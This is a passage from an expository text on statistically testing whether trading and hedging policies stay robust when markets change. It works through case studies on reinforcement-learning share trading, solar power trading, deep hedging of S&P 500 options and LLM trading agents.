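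The half-year contains about fourteen such windows. Neighbouring windows share twelve of their thirteen weeks, and only the first and last do not overlap. If weekly results are independent, the average over all fourteen windows is about as precise as the average of 1.6 independent three-month results. A plain average of the 26 weeks would be as precise as the average of two. The rolling average is less precise because it counts each of the two middle weeks thirteen times and the first and last weeks only once. A standard error calculated as if the fourteen windows were independent would be roughly a fifth of the right size.

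This reweighting reverses the result for Microsoft. The policy beat buy-and-hold on that share over the whole half-year (47% against 37%) but trailed it in the rolling average (30% against 50%), although both comparisons use the same 122 days. Nearly every window also contains the largest shock of the half-year, when share prices fell sharply after the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025 and then rebounded.

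The check supports the claim that the average advantage of Deng and colleagues' policy over buy-and-hold does not depend on the exact start and end dates within those six months. This is narrower than their conclusion that the policy generalises better across changing market conditions than its rivals. They also did not retrain the policy between windows, so the results are for a frozen policy.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

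In 1995 Diebold and Mariano published a test for comparing two forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic that works for many kinds of loss, and it can equally compare the costs or profits of two policies. Let dₜ be the difference between the two policies' results on day t. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero:

E[dₜ] = 0.

The test statistic is the average difference divided by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation:

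DM = d̄ / √(V/n),

V = γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) × γₖ, summed over k = 1, …, L.

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart, and L is the number of days over which the tester expects dependence. This version of V is the Newey–West estimator. If the null hypothesis is true and the record is long, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

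Suppose a new policy saves the bread shop an average of $0.60 a day over 250 days, with a standard deviation of $4 and an autocorrelation of 0.3. Ignoring the autocorrelation gives a t-statistic of 2.37 and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) of 0.02. With L = 5, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 1.84 and the p-value is 0.07. The full correction, with an effective sample of 135 days, would give a statistic of 1.74. Newey–West corrects slightly too little here because its weights shrink the covariances.

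Without the weights, however, V can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this often happens with standard versions of the test when samples are small and forecasts are made several steps ahead.

Diebold stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that he and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, and that much of the later literature misused it to compare models. Similarly, a significant result for policies applies only to the two retraining procedures compared, over the period tested.

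### When the better policy changes

The average difference between two policies can be zero even if one is much better for five years and much worse for the next five. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that if the expected difference varies over time, the false-alarm rate of the standard Diebold–Mariano test falls to zero in large samples. The test can also become worse at detecting real differences. A likely reason is that slow swings in the expected difference look like autocorrelation and inflate V.

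Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed following the difference over time. Their fluctuation test takes the sum of the differences in a moving window of m periods and standardises it:

Fₜ = (sum of the m differences around t) / √(V × m).

The null hypothesis is that the two methods perform equally well at every date. The tester rejects it if Fₜ is further from zero than a threshold at any date. Checking many dates makes a false rejection more likely, so the threshold at the 5% level is higher than the usual 1.96. It is about 2.8 for a window covering half the record. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test* documents software for the test that, by default, estimates V from the full record.

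If a new policy is ahead by half a standard deviation for five years of monthly results and then behind by the same amount for another five, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero. In units of the ordinary monthly variance, V is 1.25, because the reversal adds 0.25. Over the first 60 months, the fluctuation statistic is 30/√(1.25 × 60), or about 3.5, so the test detects the change. But if the tester corrects for four months of autocorrelation, the reversal is counted as autocorrelation and raises V to about 2.2, which lowers the statistic to 2.6, below the threshold. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest testing the differences directly for breaks in their mean instead.

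Giacomini and Rossi's paper also contains a one-time reversal test, whose alternative hypothesis is that one method was always better or that the ranking changed once. Neither test estimates the number of regimes. Rossi (2021) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. If a new regime hurts two policies equally, the difference between them stays the same while both lose money.

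### Resampling days, windows and training runs

The standard errors of Sharpe ratios and maximum drawdowns are harder to calculate, so testers often estimate them with a block bootstrap. As in the S&P 500 study of risk forecasts, they resample blocks of consecutive days and join them into new records of the original length. They then recalculate the measure on each record and use the standard deviation of the results as its standard error. When comparing two policies, the tester should draw the same dates for both, so that each day's shocks affect both policies, as they did in the original record.

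Blocks must be long enough to preserve the dependence between days, but longer blocks leave fewer separate pieces to draw. A 250-day record contains 25 separate blocks of ten days but only four of 60 days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets* (Kashif and Ślepaczuk, 2026) used the stationary bootstrap, in which block lengths are random. After drawing each day, the procedure jumps to a random date with a fixed probability and otherwise continues to the next day of the record. If that probability is 10%, blocks last ten days on average. Resampling cannot produce a regime that is missing from the record, whatever the block length.

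A two-stage bootstrap suits results with two levels, such as several training runs in each test window. It draws windows with replacement and then draws training runs within each chosen window. Suppose a policy's gains in four windows are 4, 30, 12 and 34, each averaged over five training runs, and the runs within each window have a standard deviation of 3. The average gain is 20, but its standard error depends heavily on how it is calculated.

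| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Keep the four windows and resample only the training runs | 0.6 |
| Resample all 20 results as if they were independent | 2.8 |
| Two-stage bootstrap | 6.2 |
| Usual formula, applied to the four window averages | 7.2 |

The smallest figure suits someone who wants to know how lucky the training runs were in these four windows. An owner who cares about the next window needs one of the two larger figures. Even the two-stage bootstrap is too optimistic here, because it treats the four windows as the whole population and assumes that windows are independent, which successive windows from one regime are not.

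### Testing after every window

The methods so far assume that the tester chose the length of the record in advance. An owner who repeats such a test after every new window and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in simulations for all the classical dominance tests it compares. It also develops anytime-valid tests, which keep the total false-alarm rate below a chosen level however often the owner checks the results.

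Let X be the outcome of the current policy and Y that of a new one. The null hypothesis is that X dominates Y at first order:

P(X ≤ z) ≤ P(Y ≤ z) for every z.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that, for at least one level z, the new policy is more likely than the current one to exceed z, but not that the new policy dominates. For policies A and B from the comparison of distributions, the null hypothesis is false whichever policy is treated as the new one, because A has higher good outcomes and B has a higher worst outcome. With enough data, the test would reject it in both cases, and the choice would depend on the owner's attitude to risk.

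The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and a threshold z, and stakes a fraction λ of the money on each new pair of outcomes. If X is at or below z and Y is above it, the stake doubles. If Y is at or below z and X is above it, the stake is lost. Otherwise the tester gets it back. Each round therefore multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (1[X ≤ z] − 1[Y ≤ z]),

where 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, this factor is at most 1 on average. By a 1939 inequality of Ville, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the tester can reject at the 5% level as soon as it does. Arnold and colleagues spread the bets over many thresholds, so nobody has to know the right one in advance.

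A few windows provide little evidence. Even a tester who stakes everything and wins every bet needs five windows to reach $20, since four doublings give only $16. For A and B, a tester who knew the best threshold would win one bet in five and lose none, so reaching $20 would take 25 windows on average, or 25 years with yearly windows.

Arnold and colleagues assume that the pairs (X, Y) are independent and always come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails in a changing environment. The betting argument still works for a stricter null hypothesis, that X dominates Y in every window given everything that happened before it. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that Y had an advantage at some level in some window, possibly in a regime that has ended.

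### The best of many backtests

Researchers usually test more than one policy. If they try a hundred and report the best, its record will look good even if none of the policies has any merit. Kashif and Ślepaczuk point to two measures of this problem: the probability of backtest overfitting, which they credit to Bailey and colleagues, and the deflated Sharpe ratio, which they credit to López de Prado.

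To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, the tester divides the record into an even number of blocks and considers every way of assigning half of them to selection and half to testing. For each split, the tester picks the policy with the best result on the selection blocks and ranks it on the test blocks. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen policy finishes below the median. Here are three policies' results in four blocks:

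| Policy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | −4 | −6 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| R | −6 | −4 | 6 | 8 |

If the tester selects on blocks 1 and 2, P has the highest total, 14, but then has the lowest on blocks 3 and 4, −10. The chosen policy comes last in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability is 67%. This happens because the regime changed after block 2, which made P worse and R better. Some splits also use later blocks to choose a policy for earlier ones, so the estimate measures how unreliable the selection is and does not forecast the next period.

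The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce. If N independent policies have a true Sharpe ratio of zero and their estimates have standard deviation s, the expected maximum is about

SR₀ = s × [(1 − g) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, g is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. With 100 policies, the bracket is 2.53. Over five years, s is roughly 1/√5 = 0.45, so the best of 100 worthless policies will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.13.

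For returns close to normal, the deflated ratio is

Φ((SR − SR₀) × √years).

The full formula also adjusts for skewness and heavy tails. If the winner has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, a test that doesn't account for the other 99 policies would give 99.96% confidence that its true ratio is above zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio is only about 80%.

N should include every version the researchers tried, even those they dropped early, but readers can rarely check this. Similar policies have correlated results, so they count as fewer than N independent trials, and the effective number has to be estimated.

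### Sixteen test windows in three share markets

Kashif and Ślepaczuk trained reinforcement-learning policies to trade shares from the Nasdaq-100, the Nikkei 225 and the Euro Stoxx 50. They used five configurations, which differed in network type, reward and whether the policy could hold cash. Each of the sixteen rolling windows had five years of training, one year of validation and one year of testing, and trading ran from April 2009 to March 2026. They retrained only if the old policy did badly on the validation year or had gone too long without retraining, so the sixteen test windows may involve fewer than sixteen policies.

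The table gives Sharpe ratios and, for each market, the lowest p-value among the five configurations. The excess return is the part of the return that remains after regressing it on the benchmark's return. The equal-weight portfolio holds equal amounts of the shares with the strongest recent prices and is rebalanced monthly.

| | Nasdaq-100 | Nikkei 225 | Euro Stoxx 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, buy-and-hold | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
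| Sharpe ratio, equal weights | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sharpe ratio, best learned policy | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Lowest p-value, mean return above buy-and-hold | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Lowest p-value, positive excess return | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

No configuration had a significantly higher mean return than buy-and-hold in any market. In the Euro Stoxx 50, four of the five configurations had significant excess returns at the study's 10% level. Kashif and Ślepaczuk write that no gain in the Sharpe ratio was significant, but their results include a p-value of 0.07 for one configuration's gain in that market, which meets their criterion.

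The European result is still weak evidence of skill. The simplest correction for running fifteen tests of excess return multiplies each p-value by fifteen, which raises the lowest from 0.012 to 0.18. The four significant results also come from similar policies trading the same shares over the same years, so luck in that one market could produce all of them. The benchmark for this market is a fund that trades in New York in dollars. If the policies' returns used European closing prices in euros, exchange rates and the different closing times would also distort the comparison.

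The study also does not show that the policies have no advantage. The Sharpe ratio gain of 0.16 has a p-value of 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 0.11. At that precision, the test would detect a true gain of about 0.24 four times out of five. Seventeen years of data are not enough to rule out a smaller gain, which an investor might still value.

Kashif and Ślepaczuk also divided the record into three periods: the recovery from the financial crisis (2009–2013), the long bull market (2014–2019) and the years of COVID-19 and rising interest rates (2020–2026). They compared three of the configurations by a measure that rises with return and falls with volatility and drawdown. On the Nasdaq-100, all three configurations beat buy-and-hold in the first period and lost to it in the other two. On the Euro Stoxx 50, all three configurations beat it in every period. A policy with no real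 advantage would win all three periods with probability 1/8, so if each period is one regime, the consistent result in Europe could easily be luck. The other two markets add less evidence than two independent sets of regimes would, because the crash of 2020 hit all three markets.

### Two years of solar trading in four zones

*Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies solar producers in two Danish and two Swedish electricity zones. A producer commits to deliver a certain amount of electricity the next day and pays or receives a settlement price for any deviation. The policy trades during the day, as weather forecasts improve, to reduce the cost of these deviations.

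Abate and colleagues trained the first policy on data from 2021 and 2022 and retrained it every six months. The tests cover only the four half-years of 2023 and 2024, with about 480 test days per zone. They trained each version with five random seeds and used a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test with L = 5 to compare its daily profit with that of not trading. The p-value was below 0.001 in every zone, and the average gain was €19,900 a year for a 10-megawatt plant, about 20% of the cost of deviations.

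These p-values are hard to reconcile with the Sharpe ratios the study reports for the daily gains. The last column below uses the relation between the Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic for 480 days.

| Zone | Gain per year | Annual Sharpe ratio of the gain | Implied t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Denmark | €17,200 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Eastern Denmark | €15,400 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Central Sweden | €17,800 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
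| Southern Sweden | €29,200 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

A p-value below 0.001 requires a t-statistic above 3. Even in southern Sweden, the correction for autocorrelation would have to reduce the variance to about a twentieth of its uncorrected value to raise the t-statistic that far. If the Sharpe ratios are daily rather than annualised, the t-statistics would be between 8 and 13 and the p-values would make sense. Without knowing whether the ratios are daily or annualised, a reader cannot rely on the reported significance.

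Even if the p-values are correct, they show only that the policy did better than not trading. A simple rule that traded the change in the solar forecast gained more on average, €29,400 a year, although its results varied more and were poor when forecasts were biased. The comparison with not trading therefore does not show that the policy's gain came from learning.

The zones and seeds add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Neighbouring zones share weather and fuel prices, so four significant results are not independent confirmations. Five seeds show how much chance in training affects the results, but all five policies face the same prices on the same days. Abate and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling within each test window, which leaves out the sometimes large differences between windows. In eastern Denmark, the gain was close to zero in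 the first half of 2023, when the policies had just been trained on data from the energy crisis. In central Sweden, the median policy lost money in the first half of 2024, when buying prices temporarily exceeded selling prices in the market data.

If each half-year counts as one piece of evidence, each zone has only four results. A policy with no real advantage would be ahead in all four with probability 1/16, so even four wins out of four would not be significant at the 5% level. The two largest changes in the data, a new settlement system in November 2021 and the price spike of the energy crisis, fall in the first training window. The tests therefore cover the return to lower prices, but they do not show how the policy would perform if a new crisis began after training.

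## What it means for a policy to be robust to change

Solar producers who fear another energy crisis want to know whether their trading policy would still perform well in one. Calling the policy "robust" answers this only if the claim specifies a performance measure and a set of changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but doesn't specify clearly what that means. The paper separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes it must withstand. The amount of deterioration that is tolerable also depends on the use, and is very small for clinical decisions.

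A robustness claim about a policy therefore has three parts: this policy, by this measure, under this set of changes. Let M be a measure of cost or risk, C the set of changes and d the tolerance. The policy is robust if

M(policy, c) ≤ M(benchmark, c) + d for every change c in C.

The benchmark can be another policy or a fixed limit, such as the largest loss the owner can survive. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives a measure of sensitivity that can supplement this definition. Performance may change by at most l × ε when conditions differ from the assumed ones by at most ε, and a smaller l means greater robustness. Low sensitivity is not enough by itself, since a trader who never trades gets the same result in every market.

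### Robustness, adaptivity and good averages

A policy can also do well in a changing world because its owner retrains it quickly, but recovering from a change is different from being robust to it. Suppose the bread shop can choose between a cautious policy that costs $10 a day whatever happens and an adaptive procedure that fits a policy closely to recent sales and retrains it every month. The adaptive procedure costs $8 a day in ordinary months but $16 a day in the first month after a change. If the shop can afford at most $12 a day in any month, only the cautious policy is robust to these changes, because the adaptive procedure exceeds that limit before it recovers.

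If a change comes every k months, the adaptive procedure costs 8 + 8/k dollars a day on average. With one change a year, that is $8.67, clearly better than the cautious policy. With a change every four months the two cost the same, and with a change every two months the adaptive procedure costs $12. Whether the procedure has a good average across regimes therefore depends on how often the regime changed during the test. Even with a good average, a shop could run out of money in the bad month.

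A walk-forward test measures robustness and adaptivity together, because each test window starts with a freshly trained policy. A tester can separate the two by freezing each policy and keeping it running in later windows.

### Nine years of hedging S&P 500 options

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) runs both kinds of test. The hedger owns a call option, the right to buy the S&P 500 index at a fixed price, and sells some of the index short to offset changes in the option's value. Each day the policy chooses how many units to short. The benchmark instead calculates the Black-Scholes delta from current prices each day and shorts that many units. The delta is how much the option would gain, under the standard pricing formula, if the index rose by one point and volatility stayed the same.

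For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a new policy on all data up to two years earlier and used the year in between to select the model. The policy for 2023, for example, had trained on data up to 2021. An episode lasts 21 trading days, and its result is the sum of the daily profits and losses, without transaction costs. The training reward for each day is

0.3 − 20 × loss,

where the loss is zero on a profitable day. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid daily losses and none to increase daily gains.

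The table compares the policy with the benchmark. A negative percentage favours the policy for both variances, and a positive number favours it for the reward. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Test year | Downside variance | Ordinary variance | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −55%* | −16% | +1.946* |
| 2016 | −35%* | −3% | +1.302* |
| 2017 | −15%* | +21% | +0.409* |
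| 2018 | −37% | +1% | +0.523 |
| 2019 | −43%* | −17% | +1.205* |
| 2020 | −49%* | −1% | −0.498 |
| 2021 | −36%* | +15% | +1.674* |
| 2022 | −6% | −11% | −1.905* |
| 2023 | −15%* | +69%* | +0.095 |

Downside variance fell significantly in seven of the nine years. In two repeats with other random seeds, it fell significantly in six and five years, although the direction of change was the same in almost every year. But the two significant failures, a worse reward in 2022 and a higher ordinary variance in 2023, remained significant with both other seeds.

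Each year's result is based on fewer market histories than episodes. There were 759 test episodes in 2022, but a year contains only twelve separate periods of 21 trading days, which means many episodes involve different options on the same index path. Zernikov accounts for this with a two-stage bootstrap over periods and options.

### Why the hedge failed in 2022 and 2023

The policies usually shorted less of the index than the benchmark did, by 0.009 to 0.052 units on average, depending on the year. This makes sense because implied volatility, the volatility that buyers and sellers build into option prices, usually rises when the index falls. That rise makes options more valuable and offsets part of the call's loss, so a full Black-Scholes hedge is too large.

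Suppose a call has a delta of 0.5, and the policy shorts 0.4 units. The table gives the total result of the call and the hedge after a move of 10 points in the index. In the first two rows, the change in volatility offsets one point of the call's gain or loss.

| Index | Implied volatility | Call alone | With benchmark hedge | With policy's hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | −4 | +1 | 0 |
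| Rises | Falls | +4 | −1 | 0 |
| Falls | Unchanged | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Rises | Unchanged | +5 | 0 | +1 |

The smaller hedge is exactly right while volatility moves in the opposite direction to the index. When volatility stops responding to the index, the policy loses in a falling market and gains in a rising one.

In 2022, the index fell by 19.9%, and on 55% of days both the index and the call lost value. Higher volatility offset only 7.9% of the call's loss from the falling index. On the days when both fell, the policy's short position recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, while the benchmark's recovered about 101%. The policy's reward per episode was 5.47 lower than the benchmark's on these days and 3.56 higher on all other days.

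The same year looks harmless when judged by the variance of the final results. A loss of 1 on Monday and a gain of 1 on Tuesday cancel in the episode's total, but the reward still counts Monday's loss. A hedger who has to cover losses every evening would care about the reward, while one who settles only at the end of the episode could reasonably ignore it.

In 2023 the correlation between the index and implied volatility was close to zero (−0.08), and index movements alone explained 86% of the changes in option prices. These were ideal conditions for the Black-Scholes hedge. The policy still shorted too little, so it gained when the index rose, which raised its ordinary variance but not its downside variance.

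The 69% increase is also due in large part to the benchmark, whose results had a variance of only 0.049 in 2023, compared with 1.735 in 2020. The policy's own variance in 2023 was about 0.083, its second lowest in the nine years. In 2020 the policy's variance matched the benchmark's almost exactly, but it was about 1.7. Someone with a fixed limit on risk should worry more about 2020, and someone who could have used the Black-Scholes hedge for free should worry more about 2023. Whether the policy counts as robust therefore depends partly on the choice of benchmark.

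Neither failure seems specific to neural networks. Zernikov also tested a simple formula, fitted to the preceding year, that corrects the Black-Scholes delta for the relation between the index and volatility. It too had a significantly worse reward than the plain delta in 2022 and a significantly higher variance in 2023 (by 31%). Both corrections probably failed because they assume a relation that had weakened.

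### How long the learned correction lasted

Zernikov then froze each of the nine policies and ran it in every later year up to 2023. With each policy's own test year included, this gives 45 policy-year pairs. Downside variance was lower than the benchmark's in 36 pairs, significantly lower in 13 of them, and never significantly higher. Mean profit was higher than the benchmark's in 43 pairs.

The nine original test years say nothing about ageing, so it is useful to subtract them.

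| Compared with the benchmark | All 45 pairs | Own test year (9) | Later years (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower downside variance | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Significantly lower downside variance | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Higher mean profit | 43 | 8 | 35 |
| Lower ordinary variance | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Significantly higher ordinary variance | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The old policies kept their downside advantage over Black-Scholes in three quarters of the 36 later pairs, but the advantage was significant in only a sixth of them. Their ordinary variance was worse in 31 pairs, and significantly worse in 16. An owner who cares only about shortfalls could therefore have left an old policy running for years with a fair chance of still beating Black-Scholes, but one who cares about all deviations would usually have done better with Black-Scholes.

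These 36 pairs are far from independent. They cover eight later years, and 2022 and 2023 account for 15 of them. The policies also share most of their training data, because the training window expands.

The result for mean profit is the most consistent of the three but the least impressive. A hedger who shorts less of the index keeps some exposure to it, and the S&P 500 more than doubled between the start of 2015 and the end of 2023, so part of the extra profit is probably a return for holding shares in a rising market. A higher mean profit can also lower downside variance if that variance is measured against a fixed target such as zero, so even the more durable part of the correction might weaken in a long market decline.

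### Rankings that change with the window and the measure

Zernikov compared one policy design with one benchmark. When a study compares several policies, their ranking can change with the period or measure used. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested trading agents in the simulation environment TradeArena. TradeArena includes trading costs, delays and rejected orders, and can apply risk rules that reduce or block a proposed trade.

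Most of Xue's study concerns language models, but the test over four two-year windows used agents that follow fixed rules. They traded the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether once a week between May 2021 and May 2026. Each cell gives the total return, then the maximum drawdown.

| Window | Active agent with risk rules | Same agent without risk rules | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | −15.9%, 36.6% | −35.1%, 51.0% | −34.2%, 62.6% |
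| 2022–2024 | 15.1%, 25.3% | 43.9%, 29.3% | 46.4%, 38.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7%, 27.4% | 53.6%, 26.8% | 60.7%, 38.4% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1%, 19.6% | 39.5%, 15.6% | 15.4%, 37.2% |

Each of the three has the highest return in at least one window. The agent without risk rules has the highest average return (25.5%) and the agent with them has the lowest (9.0%), but the agent with risk rules clearly has the best worst-window return. Buy and hold never has the smallest drawdown.

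The Sharpe ratio ranks the policies in yet another order. In 2021–2023, buy and hold scored higher (−0.28) than the agent with risk rules (−0.45), although it lost more than twice as much. When returns are negative, higher volatility improves the score by bringing it closer to zero, so the ratio is a poor measure for a claim about bad periods.

Xue tested the language models over shorter periods. In a single 52-week run, all five models lost money, with losses between 12.5% and 30.8%. Xue also gave four models twelve trading decisions in each of two crises, the fall in technology shares in 2022 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. When the models received accurate reports on how the risk rules had changed their earlier trades, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first by return in the first crisis and third in the second, while GPT-5.5 moved from third to first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst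 return in both, but its proposed positions came closest to what the risk rules allowed.

Twelve decisions are too few to rank trading ability, and the models had probably read about both crises in training, even though Xue hid the dates. Even the four windows vary less than they seem to, because neighbouring windows share a year. They show that a ranking from one window can fail to hold in another, but they are too few to establish which agent is robust.

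### What simulated changes add

A simulator, unlike a historical replay, lets a tester change one condition at a chosen moment, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test thousands of times.

Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, used this freedom to study how hedging policies lose robustness as they gather information. The policies had to infer a share's volatility from its price. In a static simulator, volatility differed between price paths but stayed constant along each one. With 64 daily returns, the standard error of a volatility estimate is about 1/√128, or 9%, of the volatility, so a policy trained this way learns to rely more on its estimate as time passes. In a refresh simulator, volatility had a 1% chance of being replaced each day, so old prices might no longer reflect its current value. The paper calls this condition stationary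 ambiguity, meaning that uncertainty about the current regime may rise and fall with the market but doesn't shrink merely because an episode has lasted longer.

The experiments tested two kinds of robustness. For initial robustness, the policy had no earlier prices to learn from and faced a range of constant volatilities. Policies from both simulators did well. For continual robustness, the policy first received 64 days of prices at one volatility, and the volatility changed just as hedging began. The statically trained policy then did much worse, especially after a change from low to high volatility, because it had specialised in the earlier regime.

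The next table gives a risk measure that puts more weight on larger losses, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Test | Statically trained policy | Refresh-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| All paths from the static simulator | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| All paths from the refresh simulator | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Case most favourable to the refresh-trained policy | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case most favourable to the statically trained policy | 5.42 | 5.93 |

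Over all simulated paths, the two policies are nearly indistinguishable, because only about 47% of refresh paths contain any redraw during the 64 days of hedging and many redraws change the volatility only slightly. The failure appears when the tester deliberately imposes a large change. The last two rows are the extremes among many cases, so the policies usually differ by less than these rows show. The more robust policy's drawback is a 9% higher risk in the calm case.

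A simulator can also help show whether poor results come from a difficult regime or a bad policy. Hedging losses rise with volatility even for a hedger who knows the true volatility, and Mueller and colleagues could calculate this hedger's loss for comparison. With historical data, nobody knows how well the best possible policy would have done, so a bad year may reflect the market or the policy.

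The advantage partly held on real prices. Mueller and colleagues fitted their simulators to shares in the S&P 100 from 2006 to 2015 and tested the frozen policies on the same shares from 2016 to 2025. All methods did about equally well on four common kinds of option contract, with the static policy slightly ahead, but the refresh-trained policy had the lowest risk on the other six. The refresh-trained policy also did best overall in the tenth of periods with the largest changes in volatility. In those periods, the static policy did worse on five of the ten contracts than a simple Black-Scholes rule with an up-to-date volatility estimate. Retraining the static policy every day might have narrowed the gap, but they did not test this because it would have required too much computing.

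### Training against an adversary

A tester can also search for the changes that hurt a policy most. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) distorted simulated price paths in the direction that raised a standard hedging policy's loss fastest, with a fixed limit on the average size of the distortion. The loss rose by 27% when the limit was 0.1 and more than doubled when it was 0.3.

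With only 5,000 training paths, adversarial training on distorted paths cut the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, the average loss was about 1.95 with or without adversarial training. But these tests used new paths from the same simulated market, so the market had not changed. When He and colleagues shifted the market's parameters by up to 10%, the results followed much the same pattern. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making better use of scarce data, and the test is weaker evidence of how policies handle change.

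Schneider and colleagues tested adversarial training in the steadily drifting market they had used for their drift-aware weights. Their adversary distorts price paths and gives more weight to those on which the policy loses most. With equal starting weights, the CVaR of an ordinary policy's loss rose by 31% between the sixth block and the eighth, from 6.87 to 8.99. For the adversarially trained policy it rose by 21%, from 6.01 to 7.27. The adversarially trained policy therefore started with a lower CVaR and was less sensitive to the drift, but its average result was about 1% worse. Its CVaR still rose with the drift, so whether it counts as robust depends on the tolerance.

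There is little evidence from real prices. He et al. tested policies on one real price path for each of five large US companies, all starting on 9 March 2020, during a market crash. Adversarial training improved the result for all five when the training simulator had fixed parameters, but for only three when the parameters already varied. Schneider et al. fitted simulators to the same five companies' prices in different periods and tested the policies on simulated paths for 2024–2025. Adversarial training did better in six of ten comparisons and equally well in three. The historical periods used for training and validation had more severe falls than the test period, so the study did not test whether the policies could survive conditions worse than those in the past.

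Nobody can learn from a simulator which changes will happen. Mueller and colleagues chose a 1% daily chance of a new volatility, and a policy prepared for that may still fail if trading stops or if volatility and share prices begin to move together in a new way. They acknowledge that nobody can validate stationary ambiguity directly on real data, because it is a principle for designing simulators. The size of an adversary's budget is hard to choose for the same reason. He and colleagues report that their results are sensitive to it, and a budget chosen on past data may not suit future changes.

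### From past windows to future robustness

Someone who deploys a policy because its predecessors did well in past windows relies on an argument with several premises:

1. The replay reproduces the conditions in which the owner will use the policy.
2. The past advantage was more than luck.
3. The past windows contained changes of the kind the owner fears.
4. The next change will be no worse for the policy than those.
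5. The newly trained policy will behave like its predecessors.

If all five hold, the new policy should stay within the owner's tolerance in the next period. Each of them is open to doubt.

A replay usually leaves out some of the conditions of real use. Zernikov's results assume that the hedger trades at the midpoint between buying and selling prices and pays no trading costs. The owner can add trading costs to the replay, but not the effect of the policy's own trades on prices. In a market as large as the S&P 500, that effect is probably negligible for small positions but not for large ones, so the claim should state the trade sizes it covers.

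Nine years is a short record, so luck may explain some of the result. The policy had lower downside variance in all nine years, and if each year were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. With another seed, it had lower downside variance in eight of the nine years, and the chance of at least eight is about 2%. The years are not really independent, though, because the policies share training data. Readers will also overstate the evidence if they pick downside variance from Zernikov's five measures because it looks best. It is a natural measure to choose in advance, since Zernikov trained the policies to avoid losses. But the training reward itself is the most natural choice, and by that measure the record is weaker, with five significant gains and one significant failure.

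The third premise is hard to judge by counting years. The index and implied volatility moved in opposite directions through most of the period from 2015 to 2023, even though it includes a pandemic crash and a long decline. An owner who fears a different relation might object that the record hardly covers it. An owner who knows the mechanism can identify which condition to look for and see in 2022 and 2023 what happens when that condition weakens. A simulator can extend the test to cases that the record lacks, such as a long decline in which volatility doesn't respond at all.

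The most serious doubt is about the size of the next change, which no amount of past data can limit. Schneider and colleagues explicitly assume a limit in a theorem that extends the bound behind their weights to the policy's losses. If the distribution of price paths moves by at most r per period, then, with a probability the user chooses, the policy's expected loss in the next period is at most the worst expected loss among distributions within a calculable distance of the weighted history. The limit r has to hold for the next change, which nobody has observed. It is also strict, because it requires that one period's distribution can be turned into the next by moving every path by at most r. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash unlike any earlier path would violate it.

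The owner can still use the theorem without estimating r, by calculating the worst loss for several values of r and finding the largest change for which that loss is acceptable. The owner then has to judge whether a larger change is plausible, which is a much clearer question than whether the policy is robust.

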